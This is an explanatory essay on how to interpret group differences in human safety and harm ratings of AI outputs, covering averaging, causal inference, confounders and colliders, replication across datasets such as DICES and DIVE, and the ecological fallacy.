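# Why groups disagree about AI outputs: what rating data can and cannot show

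## What do rating data record, and what would explain a difference between groups?

Rating data record people's judgments. A researcher or company shows a set of items to people, called raters, who each score every item on a scale, for instance from "not harmful at all" to "extremely harmful". In work on AI safety, the items are usually prompts that users might type, responses that a model produced, online comments or images. Raters from different countries, ethnic groups or political camps often score the same item differently, and much recent research tries to explain why.

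In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They fixed the ends of the scale with two examples, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a question about trafficking children across borders for 100, and told raters to use their own values and judgment for everything in between. Each of the resulting 15,000 ratings records the number one person chose for one prompt on that scale, but not why they chose it.

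### From individual ratings to group averages

Suppose six people, three from group A and three from group B, rate three model responses from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The numbers are invented.

| Rater | Joke about a religion | Advice on a medicine dose | Guide to picking a lock | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 |
| A2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| A3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
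| Average of group A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 |
| B1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.67 |
| B2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| B3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Average of group B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |

The group gap, the difference between the two groups' average ratings of the same items, is one point on every response. B1 and B2 gave the same ratings as A1 and A2, and the whole gap comes from B3, who chose 5 every time. A reader who saw only the averages would probably conclude that people in group B judge more strictly. The averages also hide disagreement within each group. A1 and A2 are two points apart on the joke and on the lock guide, which is twice the group gap.

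If the members of group B had instead given 2, 5, 4; 4, 4, 2; and 3, 3, 3, each would be one point stricter than a counterpart in group A. That is quite different from the first version, but the averages are still 3, 4 and 3. A majority vote also fails to distinguish the two versions. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as "unsafe", the majority of group B rejects the medicine advice and accepts the other two responses in both.

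More averages of the same kind would not show which version is true. Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove this in general in *Statistics in the Age of AI*. If two states of the world produce the same distribution of data at every sample size but differ in the quantity of interest, no method of estimation can converge on the right answer in both, because it receives the same data in either case and its estimates cannot converge on two different numbers. Rater-level data, which record who gave which rating to which item, would distinguish the two versions of group B, but they would not explain why B3 chose 5.

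### What developers do with the ratings

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that developers use ratings to label training examples, create a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise), and test models. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* how developers also build guardrails against offensive output by training a system to imitate human assessments of language.

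Individual ratings are usually combined into a single label or score. Oesterling and colleagues report that this is commonly done by majority vote. Safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, condense results further. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or only on the share of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless.

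People's judgments can also change the rules that a model is meant to follow. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate responses to contested prompts, and the company then adopted some changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants also rated criteria for a good response and could write their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released these criteria in a full version, with about 15 per prompt, and a core version, with at most four, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility with one another. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion in the full version was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the relevant Islamic context. The core version includes neither.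 Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

### Three meanings of "explain"

Saying that a trait explains a gap between groups may mean that the trait describes the gap, that it predicts ratings, or that it causes them. Each of these claims needs different evidence. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) is the source of this division. It sorts the tasks of data analysis into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which includes causal inference.

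The weakest claim is that a trait describes the gap, meaning that the groups differ in the trait as well as in their ratings. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) sorted over 4,000 raters from 21 countries into six clusters by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values. Most members of the cluster that agreed most strongly with the moral statements came from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Arab countries. The cluster that agreed least came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania and the Chinese cultural sphere. These findings describe the regions, but they would be just as true if moral values had no effect on anyone's ratings.

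A trait predicts ratings if knowing it improves a guess at the number a person will choose. Li and colleagues use "explain" in this sense when they write that rater traits "explain systematic disagreement". Their model of demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2.3 percent of the variance in harm ratings, and for 6.9 percent once they allowed traits to interact. A model built on features of the prompts accounted for 27.3 percent, though they point out that their design limits what traits can account for, since most of the variation lies between prompts. *EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020), a guide to data analysis for biologists, classes explaining variance as a goal of prediction, which involves no attention to the causal structure among the variables. A good predictor can therefore be a poor guide to action. Hernán and colleagues remark that an earlier hospital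 stay may predict death, but nobody proposes to reduce deaths by refusing to admit patients.

A trait causes ratings if changing the trait would change the rating. Data alone are never enough to establish this, because the analyst also needs to know what influences what, and no measure computed from observational data can check whether that knowledge is right. Even a sound causal finding may leave the mechanism unknown, which is why Hernán and colleagues consider "explanation" a misleading name for causal inference.

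Writers easily slide from reporting a correlation to claiming an influence. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) first write cautiously that psychological and moral traits "correlate with" rating behaviour. In the next sentence, they write that moral values "exert stronger influence" on judgments of offensiveness than geography or culture does. They support the stronger wording with work by Davani and colleagues, who could only observe people's moral values, not assign them.

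### Candidate explanations for a gap

If group B rates a response as more harmful than group A does, at least five things could lie behind it.

- Different values: the groups care about different things, or give them different weight.
- Different readings of the item: the same words, image or instructions mean different things to them.
- Different use of the scale: they see the same harm and choose different numbers for it.
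- Different experience: their past or their training changes what they notice and expect.
- Different items or recruitment: they rated different material, or the study reached untypical members of one group.

Several of these explanations can operate at once, and all are plausible. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical treatment of human labelling, separates a rater's belief about the right label from errors in expressing that belief, and allows for raters who are consistently stricter or more lenient than others. In Li and colleagues' data, experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of high harm ratings. Professional training may matter too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable agreement on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate,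 and traces the disagreement to their professional frameworks rather than demographics. On recruitment, Davani and colleagues found unusually low offensiveness ratings in China and suggested that these might be an artefact of the rater pool there. More than two-thirds of the raters in China were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half in every other country.

Inconsistency by individual raters is a weaker explanation for a difference between groups. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters contradict themselves about a quarter of the time, but random errors mostly cancel out in a group average unless one group makes more of them.

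The cause of a disagreement affects how to address it. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better rater training and quality control where raters misunderstood the task, clearer wording where the safety policy was ambiguous, and deliberation about whose view should count where values differ. They admit that ambiguous wording and differing values can be hard to tell apart. For example, a policy that outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood" is vague, and any attempt to make it precise means taking sides on values.

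### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the study behind *D3CODE*, half of the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language and half did not. Y(g) denotes the rating a person would give under condition g, where g is 1 with the definition and 0 without it. If a rater would choose 4 without the definition and 3 with it, then Y(0) = 4 and Y(1) = 3, and the definition's effect on that person is −1. Researchers can observe only one of these ratings, because each rater works under one condition. They can still estimate the average of Y(1) − Y(0) if they assign the definition at random, because the two halves then differ only by chance in everything else. Moral values and nationality are not assigned at random, so a difference in ratings between groups defined by them may be due to other variables.

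A confounder influences two variables and makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Suppose older raters care more about purity and, separately, find crude comments more offensive because they know less internet slang. Purity scores and offensiveness ratings will then rise together even if concern for purity doesn't affect anyone's rating. Age is the confounder, and comparing raters of the same age removes the problem.

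A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If growing up in a certain region strengthens people's concern for purity, and that concern leads them to rate a sexual joke as more harmful, then concern for purity is a mediator between region and rating. Comparing only raters with equal concern for purity would remove part of the effect of region. Measuring how much of an effect runs through a mediator is harder, and the usual methods depend on a strong assumption called sequential ignorability.

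A collider is a variable that two others both influence. It can bias a comparison only when someone selects on it or holds it fixed. Suppose a company admits to its rating panel anyone who either lives in country X or has worked as a content moderator. The two may be unrelated in the general population, but every panel member from outside X has been a moderator. If moderation work makes people stricter, the panel will show a gap between X and everywhere else that living in X did not cause. Studies can introduce the same problem when they filter participants. Davani and colleagues removed everyone who failed any of five control questions about plainly inoffensive messages. A person might fail because they weren't paying attention or because they sincerely take offence very easily, so passing is a collider, and the filter may have removed some sincere strict raters along with the careless ones.

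A variable can be both a mediator and a collider. Hernán and colleagues discuss the "birthweight paradox", in which low-birthweight babies die less often if their mothers smoked during pregnancy. Birthweight is a mediator because smoking lowers it. It is also a collider because other conditions, often more dangerous ones, lower it too, so a comparison among low-birthweight babies compares smokers' children with a sicker group. Adjusting for every available variable can therefore make an estimate less accurate.

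### The claim that values are the cause

Of the five candidate explanations, different values get the most attention. Davani and colleagues call concerns about care and purity "significant mediating factors driving cross-cultural differences" in what people find offensive. Hitzig and colleagues ask which values "drive" people's preferences when they disagree about model responses, and OpenAI writes that disagreements among its participants "reveal value tradeoffs and cultural divides". "Drive" implies causation, so the claim to test is that groups disagree about AI outputs because they hold different values.

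To test it, researchers need to measure values, usually with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere base their morality on the same few intuitions but weight them differently. The original had 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, partly because its scores did not compare well across countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They used data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality, the wish for equal shares, and proportionality, the wish for rewards that match contributions.

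The revised form, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, six for each foundation. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("extremely well"), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six answers. One care statement is "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." One purity statement is "It upsets me when people use foul language like it is nothing." This purity statement complicates research on offensive text because someone who dislikes swearing may agree with it and also rate crude comments as offensive, in which case both answers reflect much the same attitude. Changing the answer to this statement alone from 1 to 5 raises the purity score by two-thirds of a point.

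In the notation above, let g stand for a set of values. The claim is then that if people in group B had held group A's values, their ratings would on average have been closer to group A's. Their reading of the items, their habits in using the scale and their past experience must stay the same, except where changing their values would change these too. For the invented rater B3, the claim would mean a rating nearer to 2 than to 5.

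## How large are the differences between groups, and do they replicate?

Groups can disagree sharply about a single item. In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and a chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait until they got back. Of the 23 Black raters who judged this reply, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* to show how subjective safety ratings are. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap that large on about one in fifty evenly disputed conversations, and these raters judged 350 conversations. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, given the conversation's subject, but a single striking case is little evidence of how the groups differed on the other 349.

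### From one conversation to a whole dataset

The conversation comes from DICES, a collection of chats in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released it in two sets, described in *DICES Dataset* (2023). For the smaller set, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept 104 of the raters after a quality check. For the larger set, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged some of the 990 conversations. Raters answered a list of questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" was enough to count the reply as unsafe.

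This rule can enlarge a gap. Suppose people in one group say "yes" to each question 2 percent of the time and people in another group 3 percent. If the answers to the 16 questions in the smaller set were independent, the first group would call 28 percent of replies unsafe and the second 39 percent.

Homan and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to both sets together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. The model gives each rater and conversation its own baseline, so that one very strict rater or very offensive chat is not mistaken for a group difference. It then estimates how ratings vary with race or ethnicity, gender, age and education. Across all conversations, Black raters' odds of choosing a less safe rating were 1.14 times those of White raters, with a plausible range from 0.78 to 1.70. The large gap on the lynching conversation therefore does not extend to the dataset as a whole.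 South Asian raters' odds were about three times those of White raters, and East Asian raters' odds were about half. When the model included interactions between traits, South Asian women reported more risks than South Asian men, while East Asian women reported fewer than East Asian men.

Individuals with the same traits still differed a great deal. The model estimates how widely raters spread around the level their traits predict, on a scale where 1 means no spread. This figure was 2.33 without demographic traits in the model, 2.46 with them, and 2.25 when they could interact. It would have dropped towards 1 if the traits explained most of the differences between people. The share of variance the whole model explains rose only from 58.8 to 60.4 percent, but this understates how much demographic traits matter, because the raters' individual baselines already account for anything constant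 about a person.

### What share of the variation belongs to groups?

Ratings of images also show small differences between groups. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people to build DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited about equal numbers of people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and gave each person roughly 50 images. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, both on a five-point scale. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had already reported average ratings from this study, on a scale from 0 to 4. The table combines both analyses. "Chance of a higher rating" is roughly the probability that a random rating from the first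 group exceeds one from the second, where 50 percent means no difference.

| Comparison | Chance of a higher rating, harm to self | Chance of a higher rating, harm to others | Gap in averages, harm to self | Gap in averages, harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Gen Z and Gen X | 50.3% | 50.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

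All of these differences are statistically significant, including the one between age groups, which is barely different from a coin toss. With about 32,000 responses, even very small differences can be significant, so significance is little indication of size.

The wording of the question affects ratings about as much as who answers it. When the question was about harm to others instead of harm to themselves, men's average rating was 0.39 higher, a bigger difference than the gap between men and women on either question. White raters' average was 0.38 higher, nearly as much as the gap between Black and White raters on the question about harm to themselves. The gender gap and the racial gap were also both less than half as large when the question was about others. Perhaps people who react differently to an image still have similar ideas about what other people object to.

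The same study used a group association index to measure how distinctive each group is. The index divides agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders, so a value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Black raters scored 1.12, women 1.04 and men 0.98. Among Black raters, the index was 1.39 for Gen Z and 1.30 for millennials but only 1.06 for Gen X, a pattern that averages by age or ethnicity alone would hide. However, the index is a ratio of two small numbers. Reliability among all raters was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. If agreement with outsiders is also about 0.24, an index of 1.12 means agreement within the group is about 0.27. The index also doesn't show which group is stricter.

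The size of a gap can also be expressed as a share of the disagreement about each item. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, calculated this for three text datasets. No single demographic axis, such as age or gender, accounted for more than 1.7 percent of the variation within items in DICES. The maximum was 2.6 percent in POPQUORN, a dataset by Pei and Jurgens with about nine offensiveness ratings per text, and 6.2 percent in D3CODE, the 21-country dataset. Several axes together could account for more. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of raters, who agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Whether the two raters came from the same group changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

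In *PLURIHARMS*, Li and colleagues found that rater traits predicted 2.3 percent of all variation, including differences between prompts, so this result is not directly comparable with these figures. As a share of the 72.7 percent that prompt features did not predict, it is about 3.2 percent, in the same range as the results of Wang and colleagues. All these percentages measure how much of the variation can be predicted, not what causes it.

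### Why averages can differ clearly when individuals hardly do

Wang and colleagues split each rating into a baseline for the item, a deviation associated with the rater's demographic profile, and a remainder peculiar to the individual. If the remainders are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of n remainders has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. Averaging does not shrink a deviation that every member of a group shares, because the average of n equal numbers is that same number.

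For example, suppose ratings in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups' averages are 0.2 apart. If we draw one rater at random from each group, the difference between their ratings has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The rater from the group with the higher average gives the higher rating with probability Φ(0.2/1.41), or 56 percent, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If we instead average the ratings of 100 raters from each group, the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2/100 and a standard deviation of 0.141. The same group then has the higher average with probability Φ(0.2/0.141), or 92 percent.

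| Raters per group | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that the averages come out in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 92% |
| 400 | 0.07 | 99.8% |

If the two groups are the same size, each group's average is 0.1 from the overall mean. The variance between groups is then 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 1 within them, so group membership accounts for about 1 percent of the total variance. The same gap can be described as 1 percent of the variance or as a difference large enough that samples of 100 raters per group will put the two averages in the right order nine times out of ten.

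The chances of 55 and 57 percent in DIVE correspond to gaps of about 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations. The smaller DICES set has 21 to 25 raters in each of its four largest ethnic groups. With groups of that size, if the true gap on one conversation were 0.2 standard deviations, the group with the higher true average would get the lower observed average about a quarter of the time. Averaging over many conversations removes only some of this noise, because an unusually strict rater tends to be strict throughout.

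The arithmetic also helps explain why demographic traits do little for personalised prediction. Wang and colleagues gave language models each rater's traits and found small, inconsistent gains for individual ratings but clearer gains for averages. They attribute this to the shrinking remainder, which can be only part of the reason. σ²/n adds the same amount to the expected squared error whether or not a model is given the traits, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. Yet for prompted models that reasoned about the traits before answering, the improvement grew from 0.028 for group averages to 0.063 for the average of all raters. Some of this growth may come from the form of the predictions. A model given no information about the raters presumably predicts the same yes or no for all of them, so its average is always 0 or 1. Predictions that vary between raters, even uninformatively,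 tend to bring the average closer to a true share such as 43 percent.

### Which gaps recur?

The gap between women and men is the most consistent in direction. Women gave higher harm ratings than men in both DIVE and *PLURIHARMS*. In DICES, women's odds of giving a less safe rating were 1.25 times men's, but the plausible range just includes no difference, and the direction reverses among East Asian raters.

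The effects of race and age are less consistent. Black raters gave the highest average ratings of harm to themselves in DIVE, but their overall difference from White raters in DICES is uncertain. Li and colleagues found that race or ethnicity did not predict ratings on its own in PLURIHARMS. Age had one of the clearest effects in DICES and almost none in DIVE. The reported direction of the DICES age effect is also inconsistent. The coefficients imply that older raters chose "unsafe" less often, but Homan and colleagues write in one passage of their paper that older raters chose "safe" less often.

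Safety experts were stricter than ordinary raters in one study and more lenient in another. In the smaller DICES set, 30 percent of conversations were unsafe according to experts but safe according to the majority of raters, while the opposite was true of only 4 percent. In the image study, about 25 percent of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the demographically diverse raters. The two studies differ in medium, guidelines and scoring, any of which could explain the reversal.

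In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) checked whether group differences were consistent across five datasets of offensive language and hate speech, with 219,359 ratings in all. They measured these differences indirectly, by testing whether two small models of that time, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, agreed more with some groups than with others. Most differences appeared in some datasets and vanished or reversed in the rest. For example, both models correlated better with women's ratings in four datasets and with men's in the fifth. The only difference that held in all five was that the models correlated better with White raters than with Black raters.

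In POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's output had a correlation of 0.67 with White raters' average ratings and 0.42 with Black raters', but this difference may partly reflect group size. The researchers averaged each group's ratings of a text before correlating them with the model's output. A typical text has about seven White raters and one Black rater, so the average for Black raters is noisier, which lowers its correlation. A regression on individual ratings avoids this problem. It also showed less agreement with Black raters, but their odds of matching the model were only about 7 percent lower than White raters'.

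Alipour and colleagues then added what they call confounders: how difficult an item is, how sensitive a rater is, and how closely a rater agrees with their own group. The fit of the regression, measured by a pseudo-R² that runs from 0 towards 1, rose from 0.015 to 0.213. Much of this increase may be built in, because they computed all three variables from the same ratings that the regression was fitted to. An item counts as difficult if its raters spread evenly over the labels. If five labels each attract a fifth of the raters, the model can match only a fifth of them, whichever label it picks. Sensitivity is the rank of a person's rating among all ratings of that item, so it depends on the same rating that is compared with the model's. The regression also includes the rating itself as a control.

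These variables also may not be confounders. If belonging to a group makes people stricter, strictness is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the difference under study. Adding the variables did not explain the gap between Black and White raters, whose difference in odds grew from about 7 to 11 percent.

### How item assignment and recruitment can create a gap

Two groups with identical standards can have different averages if they rate different items. Suppose everyone gives severe items a 4 and mild items a 2. If half of group A's items are severe and 70 percent of group B's are, group A will average 3.0 and group B 3.4. Comparing ratings of the same items removes this gap. The smaller DICES set and *PLURIHARMS* prevent it by having every rater judge every item, and DIVE prevents most of it by distributing the images at random within each of the 30 combinations of traits.

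Even when a gap between groups is real, the choice of items can affect its measured size. DIVE prioritized images on which trained raters were most evenly split, and Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts. Their results therefore describe disputed material and could overstate the disagreement in everyday use.

In the combined DICES data, it is difficult to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of who was recruited to rate them. The ratings were collected in three rounds. The first two covered the same 990 conversations with largely different raters, and the third covered the other 350 with raters from the United States only. In the model of Homan and colleagues, the chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 11 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third for South Asian raters, but only from 7 to 13 percent for White raters. The third round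 contained more unsafe conversations by design, so South Asian raters might be more sensitive to severe content. But the South Asian raters in that round all worked in the United States, whereas many of those in the first were probably in India, and the model has no term for country. Homan and colleagues argue that imbalances in the data can't explain the result because multilevel models account for them. Such models can adjust for unequal numbers, but they can't separate the effects of two things that changed at the same time. When the researchers replaced the collection round with experts' severity ratings, they found clear extra sensitivity only among the ten Indigenous raters.

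The first two rounds come closer to a replication because they used the same conversations. In the model with interactions, Black raters' odds of giving a less safe rating were 0.83 times those of White raters in the first round and 1.70 times in the second. The first ratio is compatible with a gap in either direction, but the doubling of the ratio between rounds is well beyond its margin of error. The conversations cannot have caused this change. Few Black raters took part in these rounds, and the first round also distributed American and Indian raters unevenly across conversations, which the second round corrected.

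Recruitment can create a gap between groups even when everyone rates the same items. Suppose that in each of two countries, former content moderators rate everything half a point higher than other people do. If they make up 20 percent of one country's sample and 60 percent of the other's, the sample averages will differ by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, even if the two populations do not differ.

Decisions about which raters to keep have a similar effect. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from the smaller DICES set. Their counts before and after show that they excluded 6 of 29 Black raters, 5 of 30 White raters and none of the 22 Latine raters. Reasons for suspecting a rater included working very fast, giving the same answer every time and, according to Homan and colleagues, disagreeing with other raters unusually often. A manual check followed, but a filter based partly on disagreement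 can remove some of the differences the dataset is meant to record. The invented rater B3, who chose 5 for every response, would also have come under suspicion, and removing B3 would have erased the entire gap between groups A and B.

Larger samples don't solve these problems. The variance of an average shrinks as σ²/n only if the raters' remainders are independent. People who join through the same website or agency may share something that is unusual in their population. If this creates a correlation of ρ between their remainders, the variance of the group's average is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ², which approaches ρσ² as n grows. In the worked example, a correlation of just 0.02 within each group would keep the standard deviation of the difference at or above √(0.02 + 0.02) = 0.2, which is as large as the gap itself, however many raters took part. Recruiting through several unrelated channels would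 lower this minimum.

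## Can group averages show what drives individual raters?

A relation between group averages may be weaker, absent or even reversed among individuals. Suppose average harm ratings of AI outputs are lower in regions where average concern for care is higher. This doesn't show that more caring people judge the outputs more leniently, and measuring the averages more precisely wouldn't help. The mistake of inferring individual relations from group averages is called the ecological fallacy, where "ecological" refers to the areas people live in.

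### Robinson's census correlations

The best-known demonstration comes from sociology. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used 1930 United States census figures for the 97 million people aged ten or over. Of those born abroad, 9.9 percent were illiterate, compared with 3.1 percent of those born in the country, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a weak positive correlation of 0.118 among individuals. But across the 48 states, the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.526, because immigrants had mostly settled outside the South, in states where more of the native-born population could read. Anyone who had only the state figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate.

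Robinson made the same comparison for race, and repeated both with the nine large divisions into which the Census Bureau groups the states.

| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

The correlations for race have the right sign at every level, but the larger ones are very misleading about individuals. Eighty-four percent of Black people were literate, yet a reader who applied the correlation of 0.946 to individuals would conclude that race almost determined literacy. Group averages tend to correlate more strongly because averaging cancels most of the differences between individuals, and merging states into divisions also cancels differences between states.

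Robinson explained the mismatch with a table for each area that sorts residents into four cells: Black and illiterate, Black and literate, White and illiterate, White and literate. The correlation among individuals depends on the numbers in the cells, but the area's percentages depend only on the row and column totals. New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents. 4,000 people were both, but the totals would be the same if all of the Black residents had been illiterate, or none of them. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas are not valid substitutes for correlations between individuals, and acknowledged that this cast doubt on a number of important studies.

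### Why the two levels can disagree

We can make the same point with slopes, which are easier to interpret for ratings. Let x be a rater's care score and y the same rater's harm rating. Each score is the sum of the regional average and the rater's deviation from it. The deviations average zero within every region, so the variance of x is V = V_b + V_w, where V_b is the variance between regions and V_w is the variance within them. The covariance of x and y splits in the same way, C = C_b + C_w.

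A slope is a covariance divided by a variance. The slope across regional averages is C_b/V_b, and the slope within regions is C_w/V_w (an average, if the regions have different slopes). The pooled slope, from a line fitted to all raters regardless of region, is

(C_b + C_w)/V = (V_b/V) × (C_b/V_b) + (V_w/V) × (C_w/V_w).

The pooled slope is a weighted mean of the slope between regions and the slope within them. The weights are the shares of the variance in care that lie between and within regions, whereas the shares in the previous section were of the variance in ratings.

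In an invented example, three regions have equal numbers of raters. Within each region, a rater whose care score is one point higher gives a harm rating 0.3 higher on average.

| Region | Average care score | Average harm rating | Expected rating from a person with a care score of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.50 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.85 |

Across the three regional averages, the harm rating falls by half a point for each additional point of care, a slope of −0.5. The averages lie exactly on a line, so their correlation is −1, even though care and harm ratings are positively related within every region. If a third of the variance in care lies between regions, the pooled slope is ⅓ × (−0.5) + ⅔ × 0.3, or about +0.03. A researcher who pooled all the raters would probably report that care is unrelated to harm ratings.

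The pooled slope lies between the other two, but where it lies depends on who took part. If 5 percent of the variance in care lay between regions, the pooled slope would be +0.26. At 37.5 percent it would be zero, and at 50 percent it would be −0.10. Recruiting a more varied set of people within each region would therefore change the pooled slope, even if the relation between care and ratings stayed the same.

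The last column of the table shows what is going on. People with the same care score give different ratings depending on where they live. One equation reproduces the whole example:

expected rating = 4.0 + 0.3 × own care score − 0.8 × regional average care score.

The −0.8 is the slope between regions minus the slope within them. Social scientists call it a contextual effect when the surroundings influence the individual. But the number alone is not evidence of such an influence, because people in region 3 might choose lower numbers on every scale or read the items differently. The +0.3 is also only an association, and a confounder such as age could produce it.

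The 1968 American presidential election, in which George Wallace ran on a segregationist platform, provides a real case of this kind. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, plot Wallace's support in each county against the share of Black residents. In South Carolina, he did worse in counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina, he did better in such counties because White residents were more likely to vote for him in areas where more Black people lived. The North Carolina county results alone might suggest that Black voters supported him, but in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3 percent of Black voters reported voting for him.

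### What averages can still reveal

Because ballots are secret, political scientists often have to work with totals for each precinct. The safest of their methods is to calculate which answers are possible. Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, describe a 1953 example from Duncan and Davis. Chicago had 409,853 employed women in 1940, of whom 27,601 were not White and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Given these totals, anywhere from none to all of the nonwhite women could have been domestic workers. At least 33,674 − 27,601 = 6,073 of the White women must have been domestic workers, so between 1.6 and 8.8 percent of White women were.

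*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same calculation works for any outcome with a fixed minimum and maximum, which includes rating scales. Suppose a company reports that a panel gave a response an average rating of 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that 80 percent of the panel were parents. If everyone else chose 1, the parents' average was (2.0 − 0.2 × 1)/0.8 = 2.25. If everyone else chose 5, it was (2.0 − 0.2 × 5)/0.8 = 1.25. The parents' average must therefore lie between 1.25 and 2.25, but the other raters' average could be anywhere on the scale. These bounds require no assumptions about behaviour, but they are often too wide to show which group is stricter, and they tend to be widest for minorities.

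Getting a single number requires an assumption, and the answer can depend on which one is used. Cho and Manski give an example with two precincts. In the first, 30 percent of voters are Black and 60 percent of all voters choose the Democrat. In the second, the figures are 45 and 51 percent. At least two assumptions fit these data perfectly. The constancy assumption, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, is that each racial group's support for the Democrat is the same in both precincts. It implies that 19 percent of Black voters and 78 percent of White voters chose the Democrat. The neighbourhood model assumes that race makes no difference within a precinct, so 60 percent of both groups chose the Democrat in the first precinct and 51 percent in the second.

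In 1997, the political scientist Gary King proposed a method that combines the bounds for each precinct with a statistical model. The method allows a group's voting behaviour to vary from place to place, but assumes that it clusters around a single centre. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that the method still relies on a version of Goodman's assumption that a group's average behaviour is unrelated to its share of the local population. The worked example violates the equivalent assumption for ratings, because people with the same care score rate differently depending on the average care score around them.

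Kuriwaki and McCartan tested King's method and three others on North Carolina's voter register, which lists the race and party of 5.1 million individuals, so the right answer is known. In the register, 73.8 percent of Black voters and 19.5 percent of White voters were Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method, using only precinct totals, estimated a gap of 72 points. All four methods exaggerated the gap, partly because Black voters in mostly Black precincts were more likely than other Black voters to be Democrats. Adjusting for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city reduced the error by only six points.

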